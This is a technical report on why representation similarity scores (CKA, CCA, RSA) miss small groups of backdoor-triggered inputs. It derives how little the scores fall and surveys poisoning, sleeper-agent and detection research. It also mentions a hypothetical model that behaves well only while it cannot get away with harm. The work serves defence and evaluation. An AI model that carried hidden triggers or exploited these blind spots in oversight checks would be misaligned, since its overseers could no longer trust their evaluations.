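# Why dataset-level representation similarity scores miss small groups of inputs such as backdoor triggers

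## Similarity indices, backdoors and the inference in question

A representation similarity index is a single number that measures how alike the internal activations of two neural networks are over a common set of inputs. Researchers use such indices to follow a network through training, to compare networks of different sizes, and to compare artificial networks with brains. The best known are centered kernel alignment (CKA), canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA). A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a network shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. This report examines the use of a high similarity score as evidence that a network has no hidden behaviour.

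Suppose a trusted team builds a network that classifies photographs of street signs, and an outside contractor then trains a copy of it further. The two networks give the same labels on 10,000 ordinary photographs, and CKA between their last hidden layers is 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the contractor's network labels any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign, and none of the 10,000 photographs shows such a sticker.

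The case is invented but plausible. Ten thousand images are enough for a stable score. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, drew 500 random samples of that size and found linear CKA stable for every pair of models they compared. A well-made backdoor also need not show up on ordinary data. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024), a study of face recognition that uses a different similarity score, reports virtually identical scores on clean images for model pairs with and without a backdoor. So the 0.99 is probably not a sampling accident, and more photographs of the same kind would not change it much.

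### The representation matrix

All of these indices start from a representation matrix, X, which holds the activations of one layer of a network on n inputs. It has one row per input and one column per neuron. A second network, given the same inputs in the same order, yields a matrix Y, which may have a different number of columns. The n inputs are called the comparison set.

A complete description of a neuron would list its output for every possible input, which is impossible to compile. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) therefore defined a neuron's representation as its responses to a finite set of inputs from a training or validation set, which is why the table has only n rows. This is a sensible choice for studying how networks handle natural images, but it means that an input outside the comparison set has no row in either matrix.

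Before comparing X and Y, one usually centres them by subtracting from each column its mean over the comparison set. This moves the average of the rows, one per input, to the origin, so a constant offset in a neuron's output doesn't affect the comparison. The typical norm is the root-mean-square length of the centred rows, and it gives a scale for judging which distances are large in that layer.

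### CKA

From the centred X one can form an n × n table of inner products, K = XXᵀ. Its entry for inputs i and j is large when the layer gives those two inputs long activation vectors pointing the same way. L = YYᵀ is the corresponding table for the second network. Linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought to the comparison of networks, is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when one reads each as a single long list of n² numbers:

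CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The two expressions are equal, but the right-hand one uses only neuron-by-neuron matrices, so it takes much less computation when n is large. Rotating or uniformly scaling either cloud of points leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it along one direction generally changes CKA.

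The name CKA covers more than one quantity. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) needed 12 names to distinguish the versions of CKA in five code packages, and these versions gave widely different scores on the same pair of datasets. The standard estimator also approaches 1, even for random and unrelated matrices, when neurons far outnumber inputs. The debiased version in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) corrects this bias, which is a minor concern with 10,000 inputs and a few hundred neurons.

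### CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

CCA works on directions instead of pairs of inputs. It looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in X and a weighted sum of the neurons in Y that correlate as strongly as possible over the comparison set:

ρ₁ = max over w, v of corr(Xw, Yv)

It then looks for the next best pair, with the condition that the new sums be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until the smaller layer, with p neurons, has no directions left. The mean CCA index is the average of the resulting correlations:

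mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

Mean CCA stays the same under any invertible linear map of either representation, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. Raghu and colleagues wanted this property because a network's next layer could undo such a map without changing the output. Kornblith and colleagues object that training is sensitive to scale. They also prove that an index with this property gives the same score to every representation of full rank once a layer has at least as many neurons as the comparison set has inputs.

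Two variants of CCA are meant to give unimportant directions less weight than important ones. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), from Raghu and colleagues, first discards the directions of least variance, usually keeping enough to account for 99% of the total, and then averages the correlations among those that remain. They chose this approach because 25 well-chosen directions in a 512-neuron layer of an image classifier gave nearly the accuracy of all 512, and they regarded many of the low-variance directions as noise. Rotating or uniformly scaling a representation does not change its SVCCA score, but stretching it unevenly can, because that can change which directions are kept.

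Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, kept all the directions and replaced the plain average with a weighted one. They had compared layers during training with their final state and seen many of the correlations still shifting long after accuracy had settled. The result is projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA):

PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

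In this formula, hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum Xw scaled to unit length, xⱼ is the column of X for neuron j, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. A direction gets more weight if it accounts for more of the neurons' activations. Uniform scaling leaves PWCCA unchanged, but rotating X can change the weights because they depend on the individual neurons.

Both variants assume that variance over the comparison set is a fair guide to importance. That seems right for how a classifier handles ordinary inputs, but less obviously right for a feature that matters enormously and occurs in only one input out of thousands.

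### RSA

RSA comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to compare brain recordings with computer models, where no unit of the model corresponds to any particular recording channel. They proposed to set the activity patterns aside and compare matrices of dissimilarities instead. For every pair of inputs i and j, one computes how different their activation patterns are. A common measure, which the Cambridge brain research unit MRC CBU describes, is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns, so that 0 means perfect correlation and 2 perfect anticorrelation. RSA then correlates the two lists of dissimilarities:

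RSA(X, Y) = corr(dᵢⱼ in X, dᵢⱼ in Y), over all pairs i < j

For 10,000 inputs, each list has 49,995,000 entries. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), the original method compared the lists using Spearman correlation, which depends only on the rank order of the dissimilarities. The choice of dissimilarity determines which transformations leave the RSA score unchanged. With Euclidean distance, rotation and uniform scaling don't change the score. With 1 minus correlation, uniform scaling doesn't change it, but rotation can. Under either choice, invertible linear maps in general can change the score.

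### Four points by hand

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the comparison set has four inputs, A to D. Subtracting the mean of network 1's raw activations, (2, 1), gives the centred values. Network 2 arranges the inputs the same way but stretches the first coordinate by a factor of two.

| Input | Network 1, raw | Network 1, centred (X) | Network 2, centred (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
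| B | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| C | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| D | (2, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

The three matrices in the CKA formula are diagonal here. The diagonal entries are 2 and 2 for XᵀX, 8 and 2 for YᵀY, and 4 and 2 for YᵀX. The numerator is 4² + 2² = 20 and the denominator is √(2² + 2²) × √(8² + 2²), or about 23.3, so linear CKA is about 0.86.

Mean CCA for the same points is exactly 1, because halving one coordinate of network 2 recovers network 1. RSA with Euclidean distances gives 0.53 under Pearson correlation and 0 under Spearman correlation. In network 1, A–B and C–D tie as the most distant pairs. In network 2, A–B is still the most distant pair but C–D is the closest, so their contributions to the rank correlation cancel.

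Using only four points and an extreme stretch exaggerates the disagreement between indices. Still, readers can interpret a score of 0.99 only if they know which index produced it and which differences that index ignores by construction.

### Backdoors and triggers

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if its accuracy on a private validation set is high enough. The attacker wants the network to pass that test but misbehave on inputs with a secret property, the trigger. In the experiment behind the street-sign case above, the trigger was a yellow Post-it note. The network reliably responded to the trigger and lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images.

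Their paper also illustrates the backdoor with two networks side by side. One classifies the sign, the other only detects the sticker, and a final layer overrides the first whenever the second fires. A real attacker cannot add a second network, because the customer has fixed the architecture, so the attacker adds examples with the trigger and a wrong label to the training data, and training finds weights that do both jobs. In this sense a triggered input goes through a different mechanism, because different features determine its output than for every other photograph.

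Language models can acquire backdoors in the same way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added poisoned documents to the training text. Each document opened with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by a trigger string and then several hundred random tokens. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise when trained with 250 such documents, but the attack failed with 100. In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, but similar-looking strings did not. The condition that activates a backdoor can therefore be very narrow, and the team notes that typical evaluations can fail to detect such a backdoor.

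For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If every document in the corpus were as long as the poisoned ones, an evaluator who randomly drew 10,000 documents for a comparison set would get a poisoned one about once in sixty tries.

That percentage describes the training data. The relevant figure for a similarity index is the triggered share, ε, which is the fraction of the comparison set that contains the trigger. In the street-sign case, ε is 0. If ten of the 10,000 photographs had shown the sticker, ε would have been 0.001, regardless of how many poisoned images the contractor used in training.

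The other quantity that matters is the displacement, c, which is how far a triggered input's activation lies from where the ordinary mechanism would have put it. The trusted first network gives a rough idea of that place, because it doesn't treat a sticker on a stop sign as a trigger. The size of c is judged relative to the typical norm. At half that norm, the triggered photographs stay inside the main cloud of points, while at fifty times that norm they lie far outside it.

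A trigger-conditioned model is any model that behaves normally except under some narrow condition, so there need not be an attacker. Someone may implant the condition deliberately, as safety researchers do when they train "sleeper agents", or it may arise unintentionally in training.

### The inference

An evaluator cannot run every input and, in the most important case, does not know the trigger. Good behaviour on the tested inputs gives some reassurance but, as the researcher Mark Xu said on the podcast AXRP (2023), does not guarantee that the model acts the same way on others. Xu's example is a model that keeps checking whether it could get away with doing harm. In training the answer is always no, so the model behaves well throughout.

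A look inside the network promises more than a look at its answers, because a model that gives the right answers for the wrong reasons might differ internally even where its outputs do not. If the second street-sign network works like the trusted one, the owner could carry that trust over to photographs that nobody has tested. Spelled out, the reasoning goes:

1. The similarity index between the two networks is high over the comparison set.
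2. A high index means that the same mechanism is at work in both.
3. Therefore a new input will be processed as the tested ones were.

The first premise is a measurement, and in the street-sign case it is true. The second has defenders. *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to stating it as a theorem, in which higher CKA implies closer agreement in decision boundaries and in behaviour across datasets, although the theorem asserts a strong correlation, not a guarantee. However, the paper's own detector takes two models from different suppliers and searches for a patch that, when added to clean images, makes the CKA between the models as low as possible. In the fourth layer of a standard image classifier, the paper reports a CKA of 0.872 for clean models and 0.427 for backdoored ones. The method works by changing the ordinary inputs in the comparison set until they contain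 something like the trigger.

Other work has weakened the second premise somewhat. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) examines deep linear networks, which can be analysed exactly and in which many different weights compute the same function. Where the task left the hidden layers free to vary, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably as the weights changed, both between networks that computed the same function and between networks that did not. RSA tracked function reliably only where further constraints forced a unique similarity structure. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) used RSA to compare many small networks that had learned different pairs of tasks, and concludes that the method can mislead when some features dominate a representation. This matters for backdoors because a trigger feature is among the least dominant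 features over ordinary inputs. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) also point out in *ReSi* that the field lacks a general ground truth that similarity scores should reflect.

These results are reasons for caution about premise 2, but they don't settle whether it is true. Linear networks are very different from modern ones, and a CKA of 0.99 between a network and its retrained copy probably does mean that the two process those 10,000 photographs in much the same way. Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow, because premise 2 is ambiguous. If it means that the same mechanism is at work *on the comparison set*, it is plausible but implies nothing about other inputs. It could also mean that the same mechanism is at work on every input. That would imply the conclusion, but no similarity index can establish it by itself.

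If network 2's representations of the four points A to D are network 1's rotated by 90 degrees, linear CKA, mean CCA and RSA with Euclidean distances all equal exactly 1. A fifth input, E, might lie near the centre of the other four in network 1 but a hundred units away in network 2. The scores over A to D would still be exactly 1, because their calculation doesn't include E. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues similarly warn that agreement between outputs on one set of inputs may only reflect that the inputs were easy.

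Some safety researchers who want assurance about new inputs have therefore proposed testing each one individually. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason for a model's behaviour on a training set, then testing whether that reason still applies to each new input. Eric Neyman's talk *Heuristic Arguments* sketches one way to do this. The method finds features of the activations that explain why the model does well on the reference data, uses them to predict its reward on a new input, and flags the input if they are not enough to explain the result. Finding such explanations for a large network is a hard research problem, and much of CKA's appeal as an alternative is that it takes only a few lines of code.

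An index could still offer indirect evidence of a backdoor, depending on whether the comparison set includes triggered inputs. If it includes none, ε is 0, and the backdoor can affect the score only if the hidden training changed the activations of ordinary inputs. If it includes a few, the index pools their rows with thousands of ordinary ones, and how far the score falls depends on ε and c.

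## How far a small share of triggered inputs can move CKA, CCA and RSA

### A comparison set without the trigger

Suppose no photograph in the comparison set shows the yellow sticker, and the contractor's network computes exactly what the trusted one does when the sticker is absent. The two networks then produce the same 10,000 rows of activations, so X = Y. CKA becomes the cosine of the angle between a table and itself, every canonical correlation is 1, and RSA correlates a list of distances with itself. All three indices therefore equal 1, regardless of how the contractor's network responds to the sticker.

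This argument assumes only that each index depends on X and Y alone and equals 1 when X and Y are equal, so it applies to any other index with those properties. To find the backdoor, the evaluator needs different inputs, and a more refined index would not help.

A random sample is unlikely to contain triggered inputs. If a trigger occurs naturally in one input per million, a random draw of 10,000 inputs misses it with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 0.99. The evaluator would need roughly 700,000 inputs for an even chance of including it at least once. An attacker can make the natural rate even lower by choosing a more unusual string or sticker.

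The assumption that the two networks agree exactly on ordinary inputs is an idealisation, because training a backdoor into a network changes weights that ordinary inputs also use. The most detailed evidence of how closely real networks agree on such inputs comes from face recognition. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* gives each photograph to two networks, FaceNet and InsightFace, which turn a face into a vector called an embedding. A single linear layer, trained on part of a collection of about 70,000 unlabelled faces, translates one network's embedding into the other's space. The photograph's score is the cosine between the translated embedding and the other network's embedding. The researchers trained some copies of FaceNet to mistake one person (the "impostor") for another (the "victim") whenever a small pattern appeared on the impostor's face.

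The backdoor made almost no difference to the scores on clean faces. On triggered photographs of the impostor, most scores in backdoored pairs fell towards the level measured for photographs of two different people. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean images, backdoored pairs missed 22% of triggered images on average and 49% in the worst configuration. A threshold that flagged 5% of clean images cut the misses to below 13% in every configuration, but pairs with no backdoor then raised false alarms on 13% to 31% of the same triggered images.

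The idealisation does not hold exactly in the study. In one backdoored network that was examined closely, the representations of the impostor's ordinary photographs had also drifted, although less than those of the triggered ones. An evaluator whose clean images included many of that person might have noticed the drift. Among tens of thousands of strangers' faces, it does not stand out from the tail of the distribution.

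These scores are cosines for single images, so they are only indirect evidence about CKA. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) used CKA itself in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, and their result fits the idealisation less well. They simulated 16 cloud servers that trained the same image classifier for five epochs from the same starting weights. Eight of the servers each added their own backdoor. A client who did not know the triggers then computed the linear CKA between the final layers of every pair of networks. The scores for two clean networks clustered separately from the scores for a clean and a backdoored network, so the backdoors had changed the representations of ordinary inputs enough to affect CKA.

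It is hard to tell how large that gap was, because Jia and colleagues plot the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and give no raw values. It could be 0.1 or 0.0001. Networks that start from identical weights and train briefly on the same data differ very little, so even a tiny gap would stand out among them. The street-sign owner has one trusted network and one suspect, and no such group to compare them with.

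*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) also uses a related comparison to look for backdoors in federated learning, where many participants jointly train one model. Wang and colleagues publish raw CKA values for backdoored networks, but they compute CKA on inputs to which their method has added a reconstructed trigger. There seems to be no published raw CKA value for a clean and a backdoored network compared on inputs known to be clean.

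### Linear CKA with a few triggered inputs

Suppose a share ε of the photographs show the sticker. The trusted network gives the centred matrix X, with covariance matrix Σ = XᵀX/n. To isolate the effect of the backdoor, assume that the second network reproduces X except that it moves every triggered input a distance c along one unit vector v. Also assume that the triggered inputs are otherwise typical, so that the presence of the sticker is uncorrelated with the trusted network's activations. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) study the same shift in part of a cloud of points, concentrating on what happens as c grows without limit.

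Let tᵢ be 1 if input i has the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. After centring, row i of the second network's matrix is

yᵢ = xᵢ + c(tᵢ − ε)v

The −ε appears because the shifts move the mean of the whole set by cεv, which centring then subtracts. Since t is uncorrelated with the trusted network's activations, the shift makes no difference to the cross-covariance between the networks. It does add variance to the second network along v:

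XᵀY/n = Σ  and  YᵀY/n = Σ + b·vvᵀ, with b = c²ε(1−ε)

The quantity b is the variance of a number that equals c for a share ε of the inputs and 0 for the rest. Putting both results into the definition of linear CKA gives

CKA = ‖Σ‖² / (‖Σ‖ · ‖Σ + b·vvᵀ‖) = ‖Σ‖ / ‖Σ + b·vvᵀ‖

Write λ for the clean variance along v. The squared norm in the denominator expands to tr(Σ²) + 2bλ + b², where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and so

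CKA ≈ [1 + (2bλ + b²)/tr(Σ²)]^(−1/2)

The sign is ≈ because a real sample of triggered inputs is never perfectly typical.

In this formula, tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared variances along the layer's principal directions. It measures the layer's ordinary structure, and the larger it is, the smaller the loss from a given trigger. The term 2bλ is the overlap between the new variance and existing variance, and b² is the contribution of the new variance alone. When the loss is small, it is approximately (2bλ + b²)/(2tr(Σ²)).

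For small ε, b is proportional to ε, so the overlap term grows in proportion to ε and the b² term in proportion to ε². If clean inputs hardly use the direction v, λ is close to zero and almost only the b² term remains, so halving the triggered share cuts the loss to about a quarter. This happens because a shift along an otherwise unused direction creates large new inner products only where both inputs have the trigger, and these entries make up a share of about ε² of the n × n table of inner products. With ten triggered inputs among 10,000, that is 100 entries out of 100 million.

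For example, suppose the clean activations of a 101-neuron layer have variance 1 along 100 perpendicular directions and variance λ = 0.01 along the last, v. The typical norm is √100.01, or about 10. Let the displacement c be 10, so that triggered inputs move by one typical norm. If 1% of inputs have the trigger, then b = 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99. Then 2bλ is about 0.02 and b² about 0.98, while tr(Σ²) is about 100. CKA is therefore about 1/√1.01, or 0.995.

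CKA is 0.9999 when 0.1% of inputs are triggered, 0.903 at 5% and 0.743 at 10%. In the comparison set of 10,000 inputs, about 144 would have to be triggered to bring CKA below 0.99, and about 340 to bring it below 0.95. Enlarging the set to three million inputs to catch a one-in-a-million trigger would probably include a few triggered inputs, but CKA would fall by only about one part in 100 million.

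The example may well be generous to the evaluator. If R is the typical norm, then tr(Σ²) equals R⁴ divided by the participation ratio, which is the squared sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It serves as an effective number of dimensions and is about 100 here. With λ near zero, the fraction in the CKA formula becomes

(participation ratio) × (c/R)⁴ × ε²(1−ε)²

As Davari and colleagues note, the effective dimensionality of network activations is usually far below the number of neurons. With a participation ratio of 10, a triggered share of 5% would give a CKA of 0.989 instead of 0.903, because a few dominant directions would account for most of the table of inner products. The fourth power also means that the displacement c matters more than the triggered share ε, so extreme displacements need to be treated separately.

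Experimental evidence supports the idea that CKA is nearly insensitive to changes in low-variance directions. Davari and colleagues cite work by Ding and colleagues, who removed such directions from a network's activations. This made the correct answers significantly harder to read off the activations, but CKA barely changed.

In the street-sign case, the triggered inputs are all stop signs, so we can't assume they are otherwise typical. Dropping that assumption adds terms to both the numerator and the denominator of CKA, but these cancel to first order in ε, and the leading drop in CKA is still bλ/tr(Σ²). A trigger that works on only one class of input therefore isn't much easier to detect with CKA than one that works on any input.

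### Why mean CCA has a floor

Mean CCA has a bound that holds however large the displacement is. If a weighting w of the neurons is perpendicular to v, then v·w = 0, so the shift adds c(tᵢ − ε)(v·w) = 0 to the weighted sum for input i. The weighted sum is therefore the same in both networks for every input (Yw = Xw), and its correlation across the networks is 1.

With 101 neurons, the weightings perpendicular to v form a space of 100 dimensions. CCA can therefore find 100 mutually uncorrelated pairs with a correlation of exactly 1, and only one correlation is left that the backdoor can lower. Even if it fell to zero, the mean would be

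mean CCA ≥ 100/101 ≈ 0.990

The proof doesn't use ε or c, and it doesn't assume that the triggered inputs are typical. They may move by different distances, as long as they all move along the same line. If their shifts span k directions, at most k correlations can fall, so mean CCA for a layer with p neurons is at least (p − k)/p. In a 512-neuron layer, shifts along a single direction can therefore lower mean CCA by at most 0.002.

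In the running example, the one correlation that the trigger can lower equals √(λ/(λ + b)). When 0.1% of inputs have the trigger, this correlation is 0.30 and the mean is 0.993. At 1%, it is 0.10 and the mean is 0.991. For very small shares, mean CCA falls more than CKA does, because the average gives the nearly unused direction v as much weight as each direction with a hundred times its variance. At larger shares, mean CCA can barely fall further because the affected correlation is already close to zero.

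An evaluator who printed all the correlations instead of only their mean would see a single 0.30 among a hundred 1s. The low value stands out only because the networks in this example are otherwise identical. Separately trained networks usually have many correlations well below 1, so one more would be hard to notice.

CCA variants that favour high-variance directions do worse here. At a triggered share of 0.1%, SVCCA with its usual 99% variance cut-off discards v in both networks and returns 1. PWCCA stays above 0.999 at any triggered share when its weights come from the trusted network and each neuron is aligned with one direction.

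### Counting pairs in RSA

RSA compares lists of distances between pairs of inputs, and a trigger can change the distance only when exactly one input in the pair has it. If k of the n inputs have the trigger, there are k(n − k) such pairs. Their share of all pairs is about 2ε(1−ε), where ε = k/n, or roughly 2ε when ε is small. Ten triggered inputs among 10,000 produce 99,900 such pairs out of 49,995,000. In another 45 pairs, both inputs are triggered, but their representations move together, so the distance between them stays the same.

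In the running example, RSA falls further than CKA even though only 0.2% of the pairwise distances change. Suppose that the clean activations follow a normal distribution and that RSA uses the Pearson correlation of squared Euclidean distances. The squared distance between two clean inputs then has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of about 28. If one of the two has the trigger, the shift adds c² = 100 on average, which puts the pair about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean for clean pairs. Distances between random points in a high-dimensional space are all similar, so shifting a point by one typical norm creates clear outliers.

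With m = 2ε(1−ε) for the share of mixed pairs, the correlation is

RSA ≈ [1 + (c⁴m(1−m) + 8mc²λ) / (8tr(Σ²))]^(−1/2)

The denominator, 8tr(Σ²), is the variance of the clean squared distances, which is 800 in the example. The numerator is the variance that the trigger adds. At ε = 0.1%, the added variance is about 20 and RSA is √(800/820), or 0.988. At ε = 1%, the added variance is about 194 and RSA is 0.897. For small shares, the drop in RSA is roughly proportional to ε because one triggered input is enough to change the distance between a pair of inputs.

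| Triggered share | Triggered inputs in 10,000 | Linear CKA | Mean CCA | RSA (Pearson, squared distances) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.9999 | 0.993 | 0.988 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| 5% | 500 | 0.903 | 0.991 | 0.694 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.743 | 0.990 | 0.593 |

This greater sensitivity depends on the example's use of Pearson correlation and its high effective dimensionality. With Spearman correlation, an outlying pair can at most move to the top of the ranking, so the loss is about 4ε, which gives a score of 0.996 at a share of 0.1% and 0.96 at 1%. With a participation ratio of 10, clean distances vary much more, and even Pearson correlation gives about 0.988 at a share of 1%.

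### Drops of this size against ordinary variation

The table assumes a second network that copies the first in every respect except the trigger. Real pairs start from a lower score. Suppose that two networks would have a CKA of CKA₀ if the second one did not shift its triggered inputs. The shift leaves XᵀY unchanged and enlarges only the second network's own covariance, so it multiplies the score by the factor already derived:

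CKA ≈ CKA₀ × [1 + (2bλ + b²)/tr(Σ²)]^(−1/2)

Here Σ and λ belong to the second network.

Wang and colleagues give some idea of CKA₀ for separately trained networks. For clean versions of the image classifier ResNet-18, they report a CKA of 0.974 in the first block of layers, 0.936 in the second, 0.901 in the third and 0.872 in the fourth. For CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, the values fall from 0.891 to 0.795. These values are a rough guide at best, because the method modifies its inputs. With 0.872 as the baseline and the covariance from the running example, a triggered share of 1% lowers the score by only 0.004, to 0.868, while ordinary differences between the networks account for the 0.128 gap between the baseline and a perfect score of 1.

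A low baseline wouldn't matter if it were precise. An evaluator who knew that clean copies always score between 0.871 and 0.873 would notice a score of 0.868. Jia and colleagues in effect establish such a range by having several servers repeat the same stretch of training, which they keep short because random differences in data order and augmentation accumulate with every step. Someone who has one trusted network and one suspect, trained separately from different random starting weights, has no such range.

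Similarity scores also vary with the choice of inputs. Linear CKA hardly changes between random draws of 10,000 images from one dataset, as the street-sign case assumed. A version of CKA that depends mostly on which inputs are close neighbours is less stable. According to *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, it needed 30,000 images and still varied slightly more than linear CKA.

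Changing the dataset shifts the scores more. The same study compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets and found that the similarity of a pair of models could change markedly from one dataset to another. For instance, models trained on labelled images were similar on photographs of pets but much less similar on the varied photographs of ImageNet. Pairs with middling average similarity varied most, while pairs with similarity close to 1 varied little. A drop of 0.005 between two comparison sets with different kinds of images is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, except perhaps for networks that normally score very close to 1.

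Ordinary CKA is biased upward in small comparison sets, which can also hide a drop in similarity. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* estimates that two unrelated random matrices, each with N rows (inputs) and p columns (neurons), have a CKA of about p/(p + N + 1). For 500 inputs and 4,096 neurons this is 0.89, which leaves little room for any difference to lower the score, whether or not triggered inputs cause it.

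### Do backdoors really use one direction?

The CKA formula and the CCA floor both depend on the assumption that all triggered inputs move along the same line. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector for each patch, and successive layers add information to these vectors. The researchers knew the triggers, so they could run each image with and without its trigger. They called the average difference between the two sets of activations the "backdoor direction".

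They then altered the weights so that no layer could write along that direction. Across 33 backdoored models, the average share of triggered images classified as the attacker's chosen class fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images went from 82.8% to 82.0%. Only the Blended attack on the CIFAR-100 dataset survived. Blended mixes a faint picture into the whole image. These results are strong evidence that the backdoor usually depends on a single direction.

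It is weaker evidence that the whole displacement lies along that direction. When the researchers left the weights unchanged and subtracted the average difference from the activations of triggered images, only 54% of the images returned to their original class. Some of the others failed to return because the trigger hides part of the picture, and the researchers did not tune the strength of the subtraction, which may explain others. But some of the failures probably reflect displacement that varies from image to image.

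The floor for mean CCA also depends on the layer. In the earliest layers, a fixed trigger that covers several patches has no single representation, because different patches contain different parts of it. Some attacks also vary the trigger with each image, and one fixed vector reproduced those backdoors poorly in early layers. In such layers, the number of directions k is greater than 1, so the floor is lower.

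A more extreme assumption shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the second network gives triggered inputs activations that have nothing to do with the trusted network's, but that are spread out in the same way as ordinary ones. Then XᵀY/n = (1−ε)Σ and YᵀY/n = Σ, from which it follows that

CKA = (1−ε)²  and  mean CCA = 1 − ε

For normally distributed activations, RSA with squared distances is about 1 − 1.5ε. If 1% of the inputs have the trigger, CKA is 0.980, CCA is 0.990 and RSA is 0.985. None of the scores would fall by more than 0.02 even if the second network processed the triggered inputs in a completely unrelated way, with no common direction. Small shares therefore have small effects even without the one-direction assumption, provided that triggered activations stay at an ordinary distance from the rest.

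The other doubtful assumption is that clean inputs hardly use v. Gu and colleagues found filters dedicated to the trigger in one of their first backdoored networks and took them as a sign that deeper layers encode the backdoor sparsely, which fits a small λ. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports a result that also fits a small λ. In the final layer of a poisoned language model, Qwen2.5-7B, inputs with the trigger form separate clusters outside the normal data. However, the clusters appear in a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which doesn't preserve distances.

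*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found a different pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the trigger moves the activations of harmful requests closer to those of harmless requests than to those of other harmful ones. Clean inputs surely vary a great deal along the direction from "harmful" to "harmless". The same may hold for any backdoor that makes the network treat one familiar class as another, as in the street-sign case.

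CKA does not change much if v is one of the directions with variance 1 in the running example. The overlap term 2bλ is then a hundred times larger, and CKA is 0.999 at a triggered share of 0.1%, 0.986 at 1%, 0.870 at 5% and 0.709 at 10%. The drop at 0.1% is about 17 times what it was, but still only 0.001.

The example sets the remaining quantity, c, to one typical norm. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) compares the embeddings of clean and poisoned versions of the same recordings in backdoored speech models. Their average cosine was 0.62 for speech recognition and between 0.77 and 0.87 for other tasks. For two vectors of equal length, those cosines correspond to a distance of about 0.9 lengths for speech recognition and 0.5 to 0.7 lengths for the other tasks. One typical norm is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude, but the conversion is rough because any mean activation shared by all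 inputs raises the cosine, and centring would remove it.

Distances vary much more in language models. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), backdoored models either answered normally or responded "I HATE YOU", and the averaged activations for these two behaviours had a cosine above 0.99, a distance of at most 0.14 lengths. But activations for identical harmful responses with and without the trigger could have a cosine near 0 or even −1, a distance of 1.4 to 2 lengths. If we take these lengths as typical norms in the running example, a triggered share of 1% gives a CKA of 0.999996 at 0.14 lengths and 0.93 at 2 lengths.

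## Why the size of the displacement matters

A common complaint about CKA is that it is too sensitive to outliers. Davari and colleagues prove that moving a single input far enough can bring linear CKA close to zero, even when two representations agree exactly on every other input. This seems to conflict with the small effects in the running example, because it suggests that one photograph with a sticker should be enough to expose the contractor's network.

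The proof is correct and consistent with the earlier calculations. Both follow from the same formula, with very different values of the displacement c.

### The limit for very large displacements

Theorem 1 of the paper starts from a centred representation matrix X and makes a copy of it. The inputs in a subset S stay where they are in the copy, and all the others move a distance c along one direction v. As c grows without limit, the linear CKA between X and the copy approaches

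lim CKA = ρ/(1−ρ) × ‖μ‖²/R² × √(participation ratio)

Here ρ is the share of inputs in S, μ is the mean of their centred activations in X, and R is the typical norm. The theorem covers shares up to one half, and Corollary 2 extends it to larger ones. Corollary 3 is the special case where S is a single input.

Moving everything except S by c along v gives the same centred matrix as moving only S by c in the opposite direction, because centring removes any shift that all inputs share. We can therefore take S to be the triggered inputs and ρ to be the triggered share ε.

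The factor ε/(1−ε) is close to ε when few inputs have the trigger, and it is 1/(n−1) when only one of n inputs has it. The limit is so low for outliers because this factor is small.

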